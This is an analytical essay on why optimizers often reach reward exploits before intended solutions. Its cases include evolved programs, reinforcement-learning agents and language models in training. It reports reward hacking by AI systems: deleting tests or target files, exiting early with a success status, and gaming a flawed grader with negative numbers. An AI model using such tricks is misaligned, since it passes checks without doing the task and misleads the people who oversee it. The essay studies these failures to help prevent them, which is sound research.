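# Why exploits are often easier for optimizers to reach than intended solutions

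## What the claim says and what would support it

Reward hacking, or specification gaming, occurs when a program scores high on a task without doing what the task's designer wanted. It has appeared in programs produced by automated trial and error, from the simulated creatures of the 1990s to current language models. Researchers who run such experiments have long remarked that programs seem to find exploits more easily than they learn the intended skill.

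One example comes from GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs by evolving them. It makes altered copies of a program and grades each copy by the number of tests it passes. MIT Lincoln Labs tried it on a program that sometimes sorted numbers wrongly, with tests that checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) reports that GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list contains no numbers out of order.

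GenProg is an *optimizer*, a procedure that changes a program's behavior step by step to raise a number called the *score*. Here the score was the number of tests passed. The *intended solution*, the behavior the designer wanted the score to produce, was a program that sorts lists. The tests contained a *loophole*, a flaw in a score, simulator or test that lets unintended behavior score well. Returning an empty list was an *exploit* because it earned a high score without doing what the designer wanted.

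### How the search works

GenProg is a form of artificial evolution, which works by copying, random change and selection. The researcher writes a fitness function, which calculates the score. For a walking robot, the score might be the distance it covers before falling. The computer runs every controller in a population, measures the distances, breeds the controllers that went furthest, adds small random changes and repeats the process.

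Reinforcement learning usually adjusts a single program, the *policy*, which chooses an agent's actions and is now usually a neural network. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that gets positive reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and negative reward for breaking it. The policy acts with some randomness, the environment returns a reward, and the training procedure makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. One complete attempt is called a *rollout*.

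Both procedures vary behavior, score it and keep what scored well, so the designer's intention affects them only through the score. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), a study of language models that repair software repositories, lists tricks that succeed under test-based scoring, such as deleting the tests or exiting early with a success status. Training reinforces them "just as it would reinforce a real solution". Neither procedure can keep a behavior it has never produced. If a program that returns an empty list appears in the tenth generation and a correct sort would take ten thousand generations to appear, only the first is available to select in the generations between.

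### The claim in its sources

Lehman and colleagues state the claim most directly. They write that experimenters overestimate how well a simple number measures the success they have in mind, and that it is often "functionally simpler" for evolution to exploit a loophole in the number than to achieve the desired outcome.

Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, focus on how the task is specified. Their main example is a Lego task in which the designers wanted a red block on top of a blue one. The reward was the height of the red block's bottom face while the agent was not touching the block, and the agent flipped the block over instead of stacking it. A fuller specification would also have required the top face to be above the bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. Omitting one such condition makes the specification too broad,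 and so "potentially easier to satisfy with a degenerate solution".

Part of this holds by logic alone. Suppose that every real solution earns the full score and that some other behaviors earn it too. Write *I* for the set of intended behaviors, *S* for the larger set that earns the full score, and *d(b)* for the expected number of attempts before the optimizer first produces behavior *b*. Since *S* contains *I*,

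$$\min_{b \in S} d(b) \;\le\; \min_{b \in I} d(b).$$

The easiest way to get a full score is never harder than the easiest intended way. This would be true even if every loophole were very hard to reach, because the easiest way would then be the intended one. Experiments are still needed to show whether exploits are strictly easier, how often, and by how much, so most of the empirical content of the two statements is in the words "often" and "potentially".

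*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) applies the claim to language models and assumes that "exploiting a loophole is often easier than solving the actual task". An exploit should therefore need little reasoning. To detect exploits, Wang and colleagues cut a model's written reasoning short at various points, force an answer, and record how early the answer earns the reward.

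This measures how easy an exploit is to carry out, not how easy it is to find. In one of their set-ups, the grader accepts either the correct answer to a math problem or any negative number. The exploit takes no effort once a model habitually writes a minus sign, but training could reinforce that habit only after some rollout contained a wrong negative answer. "Functionally simpler" mostly describes ease of execution. Search depends on ease of discovery, so from here on "easier to reach" means that the optimizer needs fewer attempts before it first produces the behavior.

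### First, more often, or at the end

People who call exploits easier to reach may mean that the exploit appears first, that it appears more often, or that the system is using it when training ends. Any of these can be true without the others.

The claim that exploits appear first is about the order of events within a run. Lehman and colleagues describe a case that includes some information about timing. In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved control software for the cable brakes that stop aircraft on a carrier. He expected the search to take many generations, but near-perfect scores appeared almost immediately. The evolved programs produced a force so large that the number overflowed, and the simulator sometimes recorded it as zero.

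The claim that exploits appear more often than intended solutions is about many runs of the same experiment, so a single example cannot settle it. Peter Krcah bred simulated creatures to raise their center of gravity as high as possible. He got creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, and only occasionally a tall, static tower that scored high without moving. Jumping, the intended behavior, was apparently more common across runs than the exploit.

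Lists of exploits are little help in estimating how often exploits occur, because they don't count the experiments that produced none, and their compilers chose cases for being surprising. Krakovna and colleagues had gathered around 60 examples by 2020, out of an unknown number of experiments. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), who surveyed 373 studies in *EvalSafetyGap*, likewise decline to treat reported cases in frontier language models as estimates of prevalence.

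The behavior a model ends training with depends on how fast an exploit spreads after it is discovered. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) separate discovery from growth experimentally. They trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, using grades from a larger model, and added a fixed bonus whenever an answer contained a planted feature. They use *discoverability* for how soon exploitation sets in and *exploitability* for how fast it then spreads. On instruction-following tasks, exploitation of a bonus for self-praise set in at about step 478 and then spread fast. Exploitation of a bonus for a particular output format set in earlier, at about step 301, but spread slowly. Despite its late start, self-praise took over in its run, where the total score kept climbing while the grade without the bonus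 stalled or fell.

*SimHack* (2026), which presents a simulator for forecasting when exploitation begins, starts from the finding that a model's initial tendency to exploit is not enough to determine the timing. The training recipe and chance also matter.

### The rival explanation

Dharna and colleagues restate the claim with an example from the battle game StarCraft II. A team of agents learned to run out of the area in which the training software controlled them, so the game's own, fairly competent AI took over the fighting. Winning as intended would have required precise control of each unit and coordination among several separately learning agents. They conclude that an optimizer will use whatever surrounds a task if that offers "an easier path to higher returns". This phrase combines two explanations, that the exploit is easier to reach and that it earns more reward, and the second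 might be sufficient without the first.

Higher reward alone seems to explain the exploit in CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Researchers trained an agent on the game's points and expected it to race. Instead, it circled in a lagoon and knocked over the same three targets each time they reappeared. This earned it on average 20 percent more points than human players got, and more than an agent can get by finishing the course normally. Krakovna and colleagues explain the behavior entirely by reward, because the points for targets changed which policy was optimal. Their explanation doesn't require circling to be easier than racing, and it isn't clear that circling was easier, since the agent had to time its turns to the targets' return.

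Payoff can swamp ease because it compounds. Take an idealized evolution in which each program leaves copies in proportion to its score. If exploits score $F_E$ and intended solutions score $F_I$, the ratio of their numbers after $t$ generations is

$$\frac{n_E(t)}{n_I(t)} = \frac{n_E(0)}{n_I(0)} \left(\frac{F_E}{F_I}\right)^{t}.$$

Suppose the exploit starts out fifty times rarer than the intended solution because it is harder to find, but scores 20 percent more. After 25 generations, selection has multiplied the ratio of exploits to solutions by about 95, so exploits outnumber solutions by nearly two to one. Someone who saw only the final population could not tell that the exploit was harder to find. If the two scores were equal, the ratio would stay where discovery left it, apart from chance. Updates in reinforcement learning differ in detail, but they also favor whichever behavior gets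 more reward. So only cases in which the exploit scores no higher than the intended solution can separate ease of reach from the effect of higher scores.

| | Exploit pays no more than the intended solution | Exploit pays more |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit easier to reach | Ease alone explains the exploit | Ease and payoff both predict the exploit, and the case cannot separate them |
| Exploit harder to reach | Neither ease nor payoff predicts the exploit | Payoff alone explains the exploit |

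GenProg's empty list seems to belong in the upper left. A correct sorting program would pass the same tests, so the optimizer can't have favored the empty list for scoring higher. The flipped Lego block probably belongs there too, though Krakovna and colleagues give no scores. Flipping the block puts its bottom face about one block's height above the table, roughly where stacking would put it. The StarCraft agents that left the field may be a third case, if a battle won by the game's AI counted the same as one they won themselves.

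An exploit from the same StarCraft benchmark is on the right-hand side. The designers had added reward for damaging the enemy, and the agents let enemy shields regenerate so that they could damage them again. In Pokémon Red, Peter Whidden rewarded an agent for reaching screens it had not seen before, and the agent stayed in the starting town beside animated flowers and water. Whidden told Dharna and colleagues that these rewards were "much easier to farm" than those of the next town. They also never ran out, so we cannot tell from this case whether the agent stayed because the rewards were easier to reach or because the total reward was higher.

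An exploit and the intended solution can have the same maximum reward but different average rewards during training. Wang, Joshi and colleagues' math grader gives 1 for a correct answer and 1 for any negative number. A model that can solve six problems in ten would average 0.6 by trying to solve each one and 1.0 by always answering with a negative number, and that difference drives the next update. But the difference exists only because the model hasn't fully learned the skill, so it seems fairer to attribute it to the exploit being easier. Testing the rival explanation, that models learn exploits because exploits earn more reward, requires comparing the exploit with the intended solution done well.

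Another way to hold payoff constant is to compare exploits with each other. Wang, Hao and colleagues attached the same bonus, 0.5, to every planted feature. Onset ranged from step 68, for blessing phrases in answers to health questions, to step 478, for self-praise, and in two of the eight combinations of feature and task the exploit never took hold during training. Equal bonuses can't explain these differences, which the researchers attribute to how closely each feature was already associated with good answers in the first 60 steps. That relationship held when they varied the bonus between 0.3 and 1.0, and the format exploit took about 140 steps to go from 20 to 30 percent prevalence whatever the bonus. This is good evidence that something besides payoff governs timing. It is weaker evidence for the claim itself, because the study doesn't compare exploits with intended solutions. The bonus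 is also added to the ordinary grade, so every exploit earns more reward than an honest answer of the same quality.

### What a case has to report

Most anecdotes leave out facts needed to place a case in the grid. Ulurmak and Kurban set a similar requirement for sorting measurement failures by cause, because a symptom alone doesn't identify the mechanism behind it.

A report should give the step or generation at which the intended solution and the exploit each appeared, or state that one never did. Lehman and colleagues give no such count for the empty list, which is the main gap in an otherwise clear case. The measured timing also depends on the threshold used to define "onset". Across the twelve pairs of thresholds that Wang, Hao and colleagues tried, onset ranged from step 301 to step 443 for the format feature, but only from 460 to 466 for self-praise in health answers. A single run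 is also weak evidence about timing. The forecasts in *SimHack* were more accurate than estimates from five real training runs of the same recipe, which suggests that chance still has a considerable effect on estimates from five runs.

The report should also state how each behavior scored on the optimizer's objective and on a separate measure of the real task. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends logging real task metrics apart from the training reward for this reason. In Feldt's aircraft brake example, the exploit earned a perfect score, but the anecdote doesn't include a score for a working brake, so readers can't tell how much of the exploit's early success came from scoring higher than a working brake would.

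If the same optimizer reaches the intended solution after researchers close the loophole, that solution was reachable all along, and the exploit was just easier to reach. Lehman and colleagues write that GenProg eventually repaired programs properly after researchers revised its scores or banned certain program behavior. Whidden only had to raise the threshold for what counted as a new screen, and his agent began to explore the rest of the map. By contrast, William Punch's search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms first put all the atoms at one point in space. When the physicists ruled that out, it violated another physical law, and they ended the collaboration. No one learned whether the search could have found a real structure, so this case can't show that the exploit was easier to reach than the intended solution. A fix can also make the intended solution look easier to reach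 than it originally was, if the new score guides the search better as well as closing the loophole.

For language models, another check needs no retraining. Wang, Joshi and colleagues planted the correct answer in the prompt during training, then replaced it with a wrong one afterwards. When the loophole was in the grader instead, they regraded the responses with the loophole removed. A response that fails under these changes had depended on the loophole. They also trained comparison models on the same tasks without a loophole, a control that the anecdotes lack. But they kept training each exploiting model until its reward passed that of its loophole-free counterpart, so their design determined in advance which behavior training would end with.

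## How many steps must succeed together before anything is rewarded

The number of attempts an optimizer needs to first produce a behavior depends heavily on *coordination*, the number of separate choices that must all be right before the behavior earns any reward. The expected number of attempts grows much faster than the number of choices, and many exploits seem to need only one or two right choices where the intended solution needs a long series of them.

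### The discovery-time formula

Suppose that a behavior earns nothing until *k* choices are all right, that each choice is right by chance with probability *p*, and that the choices are independent. One attempt then succeeds with probability $p^k$, and the expected number of attempts up to the first success is

$$\mathbb{E}[d] = \frac{1}{p^k}.$$

An agent that picks at random among five actions, one of which is right, has probability $p = 0.2$ of choosing correctly at each step. An exploit that needs three right choices takes $1/0.2^3 = 125$ attempts on average, while a skill that needs ten takes $1/0.2^{10}$, or about 9.8 million. The skill is a little over three times as long as the exploit but takes 78,125 times as many attempts, because each extra choice multiplies the average number of attempts by five.

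Individual runs vary widely around these averages. Half would find the exploit within 87 attempts, and about one in twenty would need more than 375. But if each attempt could produce either behavior, the skill would come before the exploit in only about one run in 78,000.

The gap depends on *p* as much as on length. At $p = 0.9$, the three-step exploit takes 1.4 attempts and the ten-step skill takes 2.9, so a policy that already gets most choices right needs few extra attempts when it has to make more of them. If the choices differ in difficulty, the product $p_1 p_2 \cdots p_k$ replaces $p^k$. A single step that comes up once in ten million attempts makes an exploit slightly harder to find than the ten-step skill.

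Independence is a strong assumption, because a neural network uses the same parameters in many situations, so a change that makes one right choice more likely may make others more likely too. A robot that must push forward at each of a hundred moments is arguably making one choice and sticking to it. So *k* has to count separate choices rather than time steps, and the length of a behavior doesn't determine it.

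The formula also holds only if there is no partial reward. If each right choice were rewarded immediately and the optimizer kept it, ten choices would take about 50 attempts. Finally, *p* has to stay the same until the first success, so the optimizer must learn nothing from its failures.

### Combination locks

Reinforcement learning researchers study this as the "combination lock" problem. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) describes a chain of *H* states with two actions in each. The good action leads to the next state and the bad action ends the attempt. The learner doesn't know which action is good in each state, so unless it adapts its exploration, it has to guess all *H* good actions in a single attempt. The formula above covers this case with $p = 1/2$ and $k = H$.

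Foster and Rakhlin contrast the lock with bandit problems, in which a single choice earns its reward immediately. A common exploration method takes the best-known action most of the time and a random one otherwise. This is somewhat wasteful on bandits, because its losses grow as $T^{2/3}$ over *T* rounds while better methods achieve $\sqrt{T}$. On the lock, its losses grow exponentially with *H*. If a task's intended solution is like the lock but an exploit needs only one right choice, as in a bandit problem, this method can find the exploit but fails to find the intended solution.

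In the version Langford presents in *Efficient Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, a wrong action sends the agent back to the start of the chain. Exploring at random then takes on the order of $A^S$ explorations, where *A* is the number of actions and *S* is the number of states. With five actions and ten states, this is the 9.8 million of the worked example, up to a constant factor. But Langford also reports that Delayed Q-learning needs only on the order of $S \times A$ explorations, which is 50 for the same lock, ignoring logarithmic factors and the accuracy required. This algorithm keeps a value for every combination of state and action it has observed, and uses these values to decide what to try next.

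So the exponential wait comes from searching blindly, and the same task can be easy for an optimizer that keeps track of what it has tried. Earlier work had concluded that learning from scratch often takes exponential time, but Koenig and Simmons (1993), in *Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, found that a small change in the set-up was enough to avoid this. Their *Exploration with and without a Map* describes the algorithm, which subtracts one point for every action. All values start at zero, so any action the agent has tried looks worse than one it hasn't, which pushes the agent toward the unexplored part of the problem. It reaches the goal within on the order of $n^3$ actions for *n* states, whatever the layout. The proof requires a finite number of states, actions with fixed effects, and an agent that always knows which state it is in.

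Those conditions rarely hold for a simulated body or a program under repair, which have far too many states to list. Neural networks can use approximate substitutes, but these are less dependable. *PC-PG* (2020) includes a harder lock with ten actions per step, on which uniform exploration has a $10^{-H}$ chance of reaching the high reward. A standard policy-gradient agent with an added exploration bonus reached the end of a chain in roughly half its runs.

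### Small gradients

Policy-gradient methods calculate or estimate a *gradient*, the direction in which a small change to the policy would raise expected reward fastest, and move the policy in that direction rather than literally guessing combinations. The gradient points toward a distant reward before the agent has reached it, but for a long chain of steps it is far too small to be useful.

Consider a lock that pays 1 when all *k* choices are right. If choice *i* is right with probability $p_i$, expected reward is $J = p_1 p_2 \cdots p_k$, and improving one choice changes it by

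$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial p_i} = \prod_{j \neq i} p_j .$$

With every probability at 0.2, this is 0.04 for the three-step exploit and about 0.0000005 for the ten-step skill. The pull toward the exploit is 78,125 times as strong, which is also the ratio between the discovery times. If an agent could learn either, its early updates would therefore almost entirely reinforce the exploit, even if both earned the same reward.

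Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019) prove a general result of this kind in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*. Their chain has $H+2$ states and four actions, and only the right action in the last state earns a reward. If the policy takes the right action with probability below one quarter in every state, the gradient is no larger than $(1/3)^{H/4}$, even though the policy's value is at least about $(H+1)/8$ below the best possible. The same bound covers higher derivatives up to an order that increases with $H$, so methods that use curvature to escape flat regions are limited by it too.

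The theorem's conditions cover the gradient itself only for chains with *H* above roughly 560, so the simple product is more relevant for a ten-step skill. The theorem also describes the exact gradient, but in practice an optimizer estimates the gradient from rollouts, and the estimate is zero if no rollout reaches the reward. *MADE* (2021) includes an experiment on the same chain in which plain policy gradient converged very slowly, as the theory predicts.

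A gradient is also close to zero when a policy is nearly optimal, so we can't tell from its size alone whether training has succeeded or never got started. Agarwal and colleagues, like Langford, point out that algorithms built to explore systematically can solve the chain in a polynomial number of attempts. Their result is a limit on methods that follow the gradient.

### Joint mutations

Evolutionary biologists study a similar problem. Some mutations are harmful or neutral individually but beneficial together. To acquire them, a population must first cross a "valley" of lower fitness or a plateau where fitness doesn't improve. *The Rate at Which Asexual Populations Cross Fitness Valleys* (Weissman, Desai and colleagues, 2009) examines how this happens.

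If all *m* mutations had to occur in one individual's lifetime, each at rate $\mu$, a population of *N* would take on the order of $1/(N\mu^m)$ lifetimes to produce such an individual, which is the discovery-time formula again. The wait is often much shorter because offspring inherit mutations. An individual with a harmless first mutation may leave many descendants, each of which needs only the remaining mutations.

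Durrett, Schmidt and Schweinsberg (2007), in *A waiting time problem arising from the study of multi-stage carcinogenesis*, calculated that the wait for two mutations with rates $u_1$ and $u_2$ in a population of size $N$ is of order $1/(N u_1 \sqrt{u_2})$ when the first is neutral. They checked this in 10,000 simulations with a population of 1,000 and both rates at one in ten thousand. For these values the formula gives about 1,000 lifetimes, whereas waiting for both mutations to occur in the same lifetime would take about 100,000.

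More mutations add surprisingly little. Schweinsberg (2008), in *The waiting time for m mutations*, shows that in a large enough population, an individual with the first mutation eventually has a descendant with all *m* with probability of about

$$\mu^{\,1-2^{-(m-1)}}.$$

The exponent is 1/2 for two mutations and 3/4 for three, and it never reaches 1, so all the later mutations together lengthen the wait by less than a factor of $1/\mu$. When mutations are extremely rare, each one spreads through the whole population before the next arrives, and the average wait is about $(m-1)/\mu$. Ten joint mutations then take about nine times as long as two, whereas under the exponential formula they would take astronomically longer.

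A lack of partial reward isn't enough to make the wait for a solution grow exponentially with the number of steps. Partial progress must also be lost between attempts. This usually happens in reinforcement learning, because the policy chooses its actions anew in every rollout and a half-right sequence that earns no reward isn't reinforced. An evolving program can keep half of a useful mechanism for many generations, provided that half does no harm. The wait also depends on the timing of mutations. *Punctuated mutagenesis promotes multi-step evolutionary adaptation in human cancers*, which combines mathematical models with tumor data, reports that populations crossing fitness valleys adapt substantially faster when mutations arrive in bursts rather than evenly.

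Tracking the chance of success per attempt over time can show which situation applies. The chance stays constant if all the choices must come right in one attempt, and rises if steps accumulate. Schweinsberg recounts how Armitage and Doll used the rising pattern in 1954 to estimate the number of mutations behind a cancer. In their model, the incidence of a cancer that requires $m$ mutations grows in proportion to age raised to the power $m-1$. For many of the 17 cancers they examined, incidence grew as the fifth or sixth power of age, which suggested six or seven mutations.

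Often the halfway stages are harmful, though. A half-built leg, for example, may well slow a creature down. Ochs and Desai (2015), in *The competition between simple and complex evolutionary trajectories in asexual populations*, model a competition similar to that between a short exploit and a longer, more rewarding skill. A population can acquire either one mutation that helps immediately or a pair that helps more but whose first mutation is harmful, and whichever takes over excludes the other.

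Suppose every mutation has a rate of one in 100,000. A single mutation gives a 1 percent advantage, while a pair of other mutations gives a 2 percent advantage together, but the first of the pair gives a 1 percent disadvantage on its own. In a population of 1,000, the paper's formulas give the pair about one chance in 500 of beating the single mutation. As the previous section showed, a higher-scoring behavior can overtake a common one through compounding, but only once it exists.

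Each additional harmful stage multiplies the probability of completing the path by another mutation rate, so that probability again falls exponentially with the number of stages. Ochs and Desai also found that populations of intermediate size are the most likely to take the immediate gain. Small populations can drift across a fitness valley by chance, and very large ones contain so many mutants that one with both mutations soon appears. A bigger search therefore doesn't always make the longer path more likely.

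### Evolved exploits that needed few right choices

The cases that Lehman and colleagues collected allow a rough test of whether the number of steps that must succeed together decides what an optimizer finds first. If it does, the exploits should need clearly fewer right choices than the intended skills, and should appear early. The descriptions make it fairly clear what each behavior needed, but only two of them include any information about timing.

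| Case | What the exploit needed | What the skill needed | When the exploit appeared | Whether it paid more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sims's walkers | A tall, rigid body that topples | Limbs and a controller that moves them in sequence | In his initial attempts, generation not given | Probably more than a weak walker, no scores given |
| Krcah's jumpers, first score | A tall body that stands still | A push strong enough to leave the ground | Not given | Scored high, no direct comparison |
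| Krcah's jumpers, second score | A top-heavy pole and one kick | The same push | Not given | Yes, nearly ten times as much |
| GenProg's empty list | An edit that makes the program return nothing | An edit or edits that repair the sort | Not given | No |
| GenProg's deleted files | One deletion | Output that matches the target | Suddenly, after several generations | Perfect score, as for a correct program |
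| Tic-tac-toe | One very distant move | Good moves throughout a game | Not given | The same for each win |
| Feldt's aircraft brake | A force large enough to overflow | Pressure adjusted throughout the landing | Almost immediately | Perfect score, none given for a working brake |

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of connected blocks, with small neural networks that set the torque at each joint. Body and controller evolved together, and the score was average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. To walk, a creature needs limbs in usable places and a controller that repeatedly moves them in the right order, but it can also score by falling over, which only requires a tall, rigid body. Some creatures also somersaulted as they fell, which carried them further.

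This fits the coordination argument well, but the size of the reward also favored falling. A rigid body that topples moves its center sideways by about half its height, so a taller creature scores higher without being more skilled, and a tall enough one would outscore a mediocre walker. Lehman and colleagues write that falling was simpler to evolve in tall creatures than active locomotion, but no count of generations supports the comparison. Sims closed the loophole by letting each creature settle before scoring began, and walking evolved in his later runs.

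Krcah's first experiment mostly produced jumpers and only occasionally motionless towers, which fits the argument poorly. A tower roughly twice as tall as the jumpers, with its weight spread evenly, would have matched their score. Standing still requires no timing and no working controller, so towers should have been the usual result if only the number of right choices mattered. Perhaps growing a body to that height took several mutations, or perhaps a useful jump needs only one strong push. Either would mean that the obvious count of steps was wrong, and any explanation that relies on counting steps after the fact has this weakness.

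Krcah then changed the score to the greatest height reached by whichever block had started lowest. Some very tall creatures, built from a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole, now scored nearly ten times as much as before. They kicked their foot off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot high. This took a suitable body and one movement, so it probably needed little coordination. But the nearly tenfold advantage would explain its success even if it had been hard to find.

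GenProg's empty list is better evidence, since a correct sort would have scored just as well, but it is less clear that coordination made the difference. The faulty program already sorted correctly most of the time, and a real repair may have needed only one or two edits. A sorting program probably has many more places where a change would leave the output empty than places where a change would fix the fault, which in the formula is a difference in *p* rather than in *k*.

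In another GenProg experiment, programs scored higher the closer their output came to a target stored in text files. After several ordinary generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores. One program had deleted the target files, and with the files gone, that program and all of its peers received full marks. A correct program had to produce the whole target output, although it could get partial credit along the way. The deletion worked at once or not at all, which matches the sudden jump. If each program deletes the files with probability *q*, one in a population of *N* will do so within about $1/(Nq)$ generations, and selection doesn't need to spread the behavior afterwards because a single deletion is enough.

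The tic-tac-toe player came from a class competition that Risto Miikkulainen ran at the University of Texas in 1997, in which programs played five in a row on an unlimited board. One entry, an evolved neural network, often opened with a move extremely far away. Opposing programs expanded their representation of the board to include it, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match. Winning properly takes a long series of sound moves to build a line of five while blocking the opponent's, whereas the exploit required only one large number. The network's designers had also made such numbers easy to produce by using an exponential function in its output units to cover a wide range of coordinates. A forfeit presumably counted the same as any other win, and a strong player would also have won often, so ease of discovery seems to explain the exploit better than payoff does.

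Of these cases, Robert Feldt's brake shows the role of timing most clearly. His programs controlled the pressure on two drums attached to the cable that an aircraft catches on landing. A good solution had to keep changing the pressure so that any aircraft, even a heavy bomber, stopped quickly without damaging the airframe or cable or injuring the pilot. The exploit required only a force large enough to trigger the overflow.

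We can compare "almost immediately" with the formula by assuming some numbers. If Feldt's population had held 100 programs and the exploit had appeared by the fifth generation, finding it would have taken at most 500 attempts. With $p = 0.2$, that is roughly the expected number of attempts needed to get three or four choices right together. We can't make the same comparison for a real brake, because Feldt only estimated, before the search began, that finding one would take many generations.

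## Rewards for partial progress and where they lead

An optimizer can learn a skill that takes many steps more easily than a short exploit if partial progress on the skill earns reward. Optimizers mostly advance by small improvements, so they may need few attempts to reach a behavior when each improvement leads to the next, even if the behavior requires many correct choices. Designers often add partial rewards to a task for this reason, which is called *reward shaping*. But if the small improvements lead to an exploit, the optimizer will reach it just as readily.

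### Fifty attempts against 125

The three-step exploit in the running example takes 125 attempts on average, and the ten-step skill takes about 9.8 million without partial reward. If every right choice in the skill earns reward and the optimizer keeps it, each choice takes five attempts on average, and the whole skill takes

$$\frac{k}{p} = \frac{10}{0.2} = 50.$$

The skill now needs fewer attempts than the exploit. If each attempt could also produce the exploit, the skill would come first in about two runs out of three, compared with one in 78,000 without partial reward. Even with 24 rewarded steps, the skill would take slightly fewer attempts on average than the exploit.

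This advantage disappears if the exploit's three steps earn reward too, because the exploit then takes only 15 attempts. It also disappears if the partial reward has a gap. For example, if the skill's first six choices earn reward separately, but the last four earn nothing until all of them are right, the expected number of attempts is $6/0.2 + 1/0.2^4 = 655$, and the last four choices account for 625 of them.

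In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego brick and stack it on another. When only a finished stack earned reward, the agents learned nothing useful. Adding a reward for lifting the brick let them learn to grasp, though very slowly. A further reward for bringing the fingers close to the brick sped this up, but the agents still didn't get beyond grasping. They learned the full task only when the reward also rose smoothly as the hand approached the brick and as the held brick approached its place on the other. The trained policy then stacked the bricks in 95.5 percent of 1,000 trials.

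Popov and colleagues also avoided partial reward by starting each attempt at a random point along the path that an already trained controller took to the goal. Some attempts therefore began with only a few right choices left to make. With reward only for a finished stack, every agent now learned the task within a million time steps. This method requires a person or program that can already do the task, but it adds no new reward that an agent could exploit.

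### Deceptive problems

A problem is *deceptive* if small improvements lead away from the best solution. The standard example is a *trap function*. Take a string of five bits, each 0 or 1, whose score depends only on the number of ones:

| Number of ones | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 5 |

Here, all ones is the intended solution and all zeros is the exploit. The optimizer starts from a random string, flips one random bit at a time and keeps the change if the score rises. From a string with three ones, removing a one raises the score to 2, while adding a one lowers it to 0. The optimizer therefore moves to all zeros and stays there, because every flip would lower its score from 4 to 3. All zeros is a *local optimum*, a behavior that every small change makes worse, even though a better behavior exists further away.

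The optimizer finds the intended solution only if it starts there, or if it starts with four ones and flips the remaining zero first. Of the 32 possible strings, one is all ones and five have four ones. From each of those five, the chance of flipping the zero first is one in five, so the optimizer finds the intended solution with probability $1/32 + (5/32)(1/5) = 1/16$. The other 15 out of 16 runs end at the exploit, even though the exploit scores less.

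With ten bits, one run in 512 succeeds. A run takes around twenty flips to reach the bottom of the trap, so following the score is roughly ten times slower than guessing whole strings at random.

In *Abandoning Objectives*, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley (2011) evolved neural networks to steer a simulated wheeled robot through a maze, and scored each robot by how close it was to the goal when its time ran out. Their harder maze was deceptive because it had dead ends that came close to the goal, and a robot had to move away from the goal before it could get there. Evolution with this score solved the maze in 3 of 40 runs, while selecting parents at random solved it in 4.

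Lehman and Stanley then ignored the goal and scored each robot by how far its final position was from those of other robots, past and present. This method, *novelty search*, solved the maze in 39 of 40 runs. On an easier maze, both methods always found a solution, but novelty search needed about 18,000 evaluations on average, while scoring by distance to the goal needed about 56,000.

The distance score had no loophole, since reaching the goal earned the most. A robot stuck in a dead end has just learned a poor behavior, and such failures may well be more common than exploits. A local optimum is an exploit only if it scores well without doing what the designer wanted.

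Novelty search did well partly because an enclosed maze limits where a robot can end up. When Lehman and Stanley opened a gap in the outer wall, robots could keep finding new positions outside, and novelty search rarely solved the maze. The method also does not favor intended behavior. Dharna and colleagues describe a related algorithm that searched for different ways to make a humanoid robot walk. When its developers removed the rule that ended an attempt if the robot's torso dropped too low, the robot learned to fall over and push itself along with its hips, its feet barely touching the ground.

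### Exploits that scored higher

Many well-known exploits came from rewards meant to track progress. In some of these cases, the exploit earned more reward than the intended solution, so even a perfect optimizer would have arrived at the exploit.

The best-known example is the CoastRunners boat, which scored more points by circling in a lagoon than it could by finishing the race. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) explains that the game gives points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. A boat following the course hits targets as it goes, so at first the score and the race seem to favor the same behavior. Dharna and colleagues think the agent would probably not have learned to circle if the designers had placed the targets slightly differently or the course had no lagoon. OpenAI's account shows that circling scored higher, but it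 doesn't describe how the behavior developed during training, so it doesn't establish that the agent found circling first.

Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm (1998) made a similar mistake in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*. They rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding toward a distant goal but didn't penalize it for riding away. It rode around its starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters. On a circle with a 25-meter radius, the cyclist gets about 50 meters closer to the goal on one half of each lap and loses the same distance on the other half. If reward were proportional to the distance gained, each lap would earn as much reward as riding 50 meters straight toward the goal, and the cyclist could keep circling indefinitely. Randløv and Alstrøm add that circles of a certain size are very stable on a bicycle, so circling was probably easier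 to learn and also earned more reward.

Peter Whidden rewarded his Pokémon Red agent for finding new screens. His program stored a reduced image of each screen and rewarded the agent whenever the current screen had no close match in the store. At first this worked as he wanted, and the agent soon left the room where the game begins. Outdoors, it got stuck beside animated flowers and water, because the animations combined into a steady supply of screens without a match. Researchers call this the "noisy TV" problem, and it resembles the trouble that novelty search had in the open maze. Because that supply never runs out and the game has a limited number of new places, the exploit probably earned more reward than exploring over a long attempt, but Whidden gives no totals.

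A later experiment, which Whidden also worked on, shows how much the size of each partial reward matters. In *Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning*, Pleines, Addis and colleagues (2025) gave their agent 2 points for each story event or important battle, 0.005 for each new position on the map, and further points for healing its Pokémon and raising their levels. They trained each version five times. The agent normally started with a Pokémon called Squirtle, but in some versions it started with Bulbasaur.

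| Version | Beat the first gym leader | Reached Cerulean City | Heals per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard rewards | 99% | 85% | 13 |
| No reward for new positions | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Ten times the reward for new positions | 4% | 0% | 0 |
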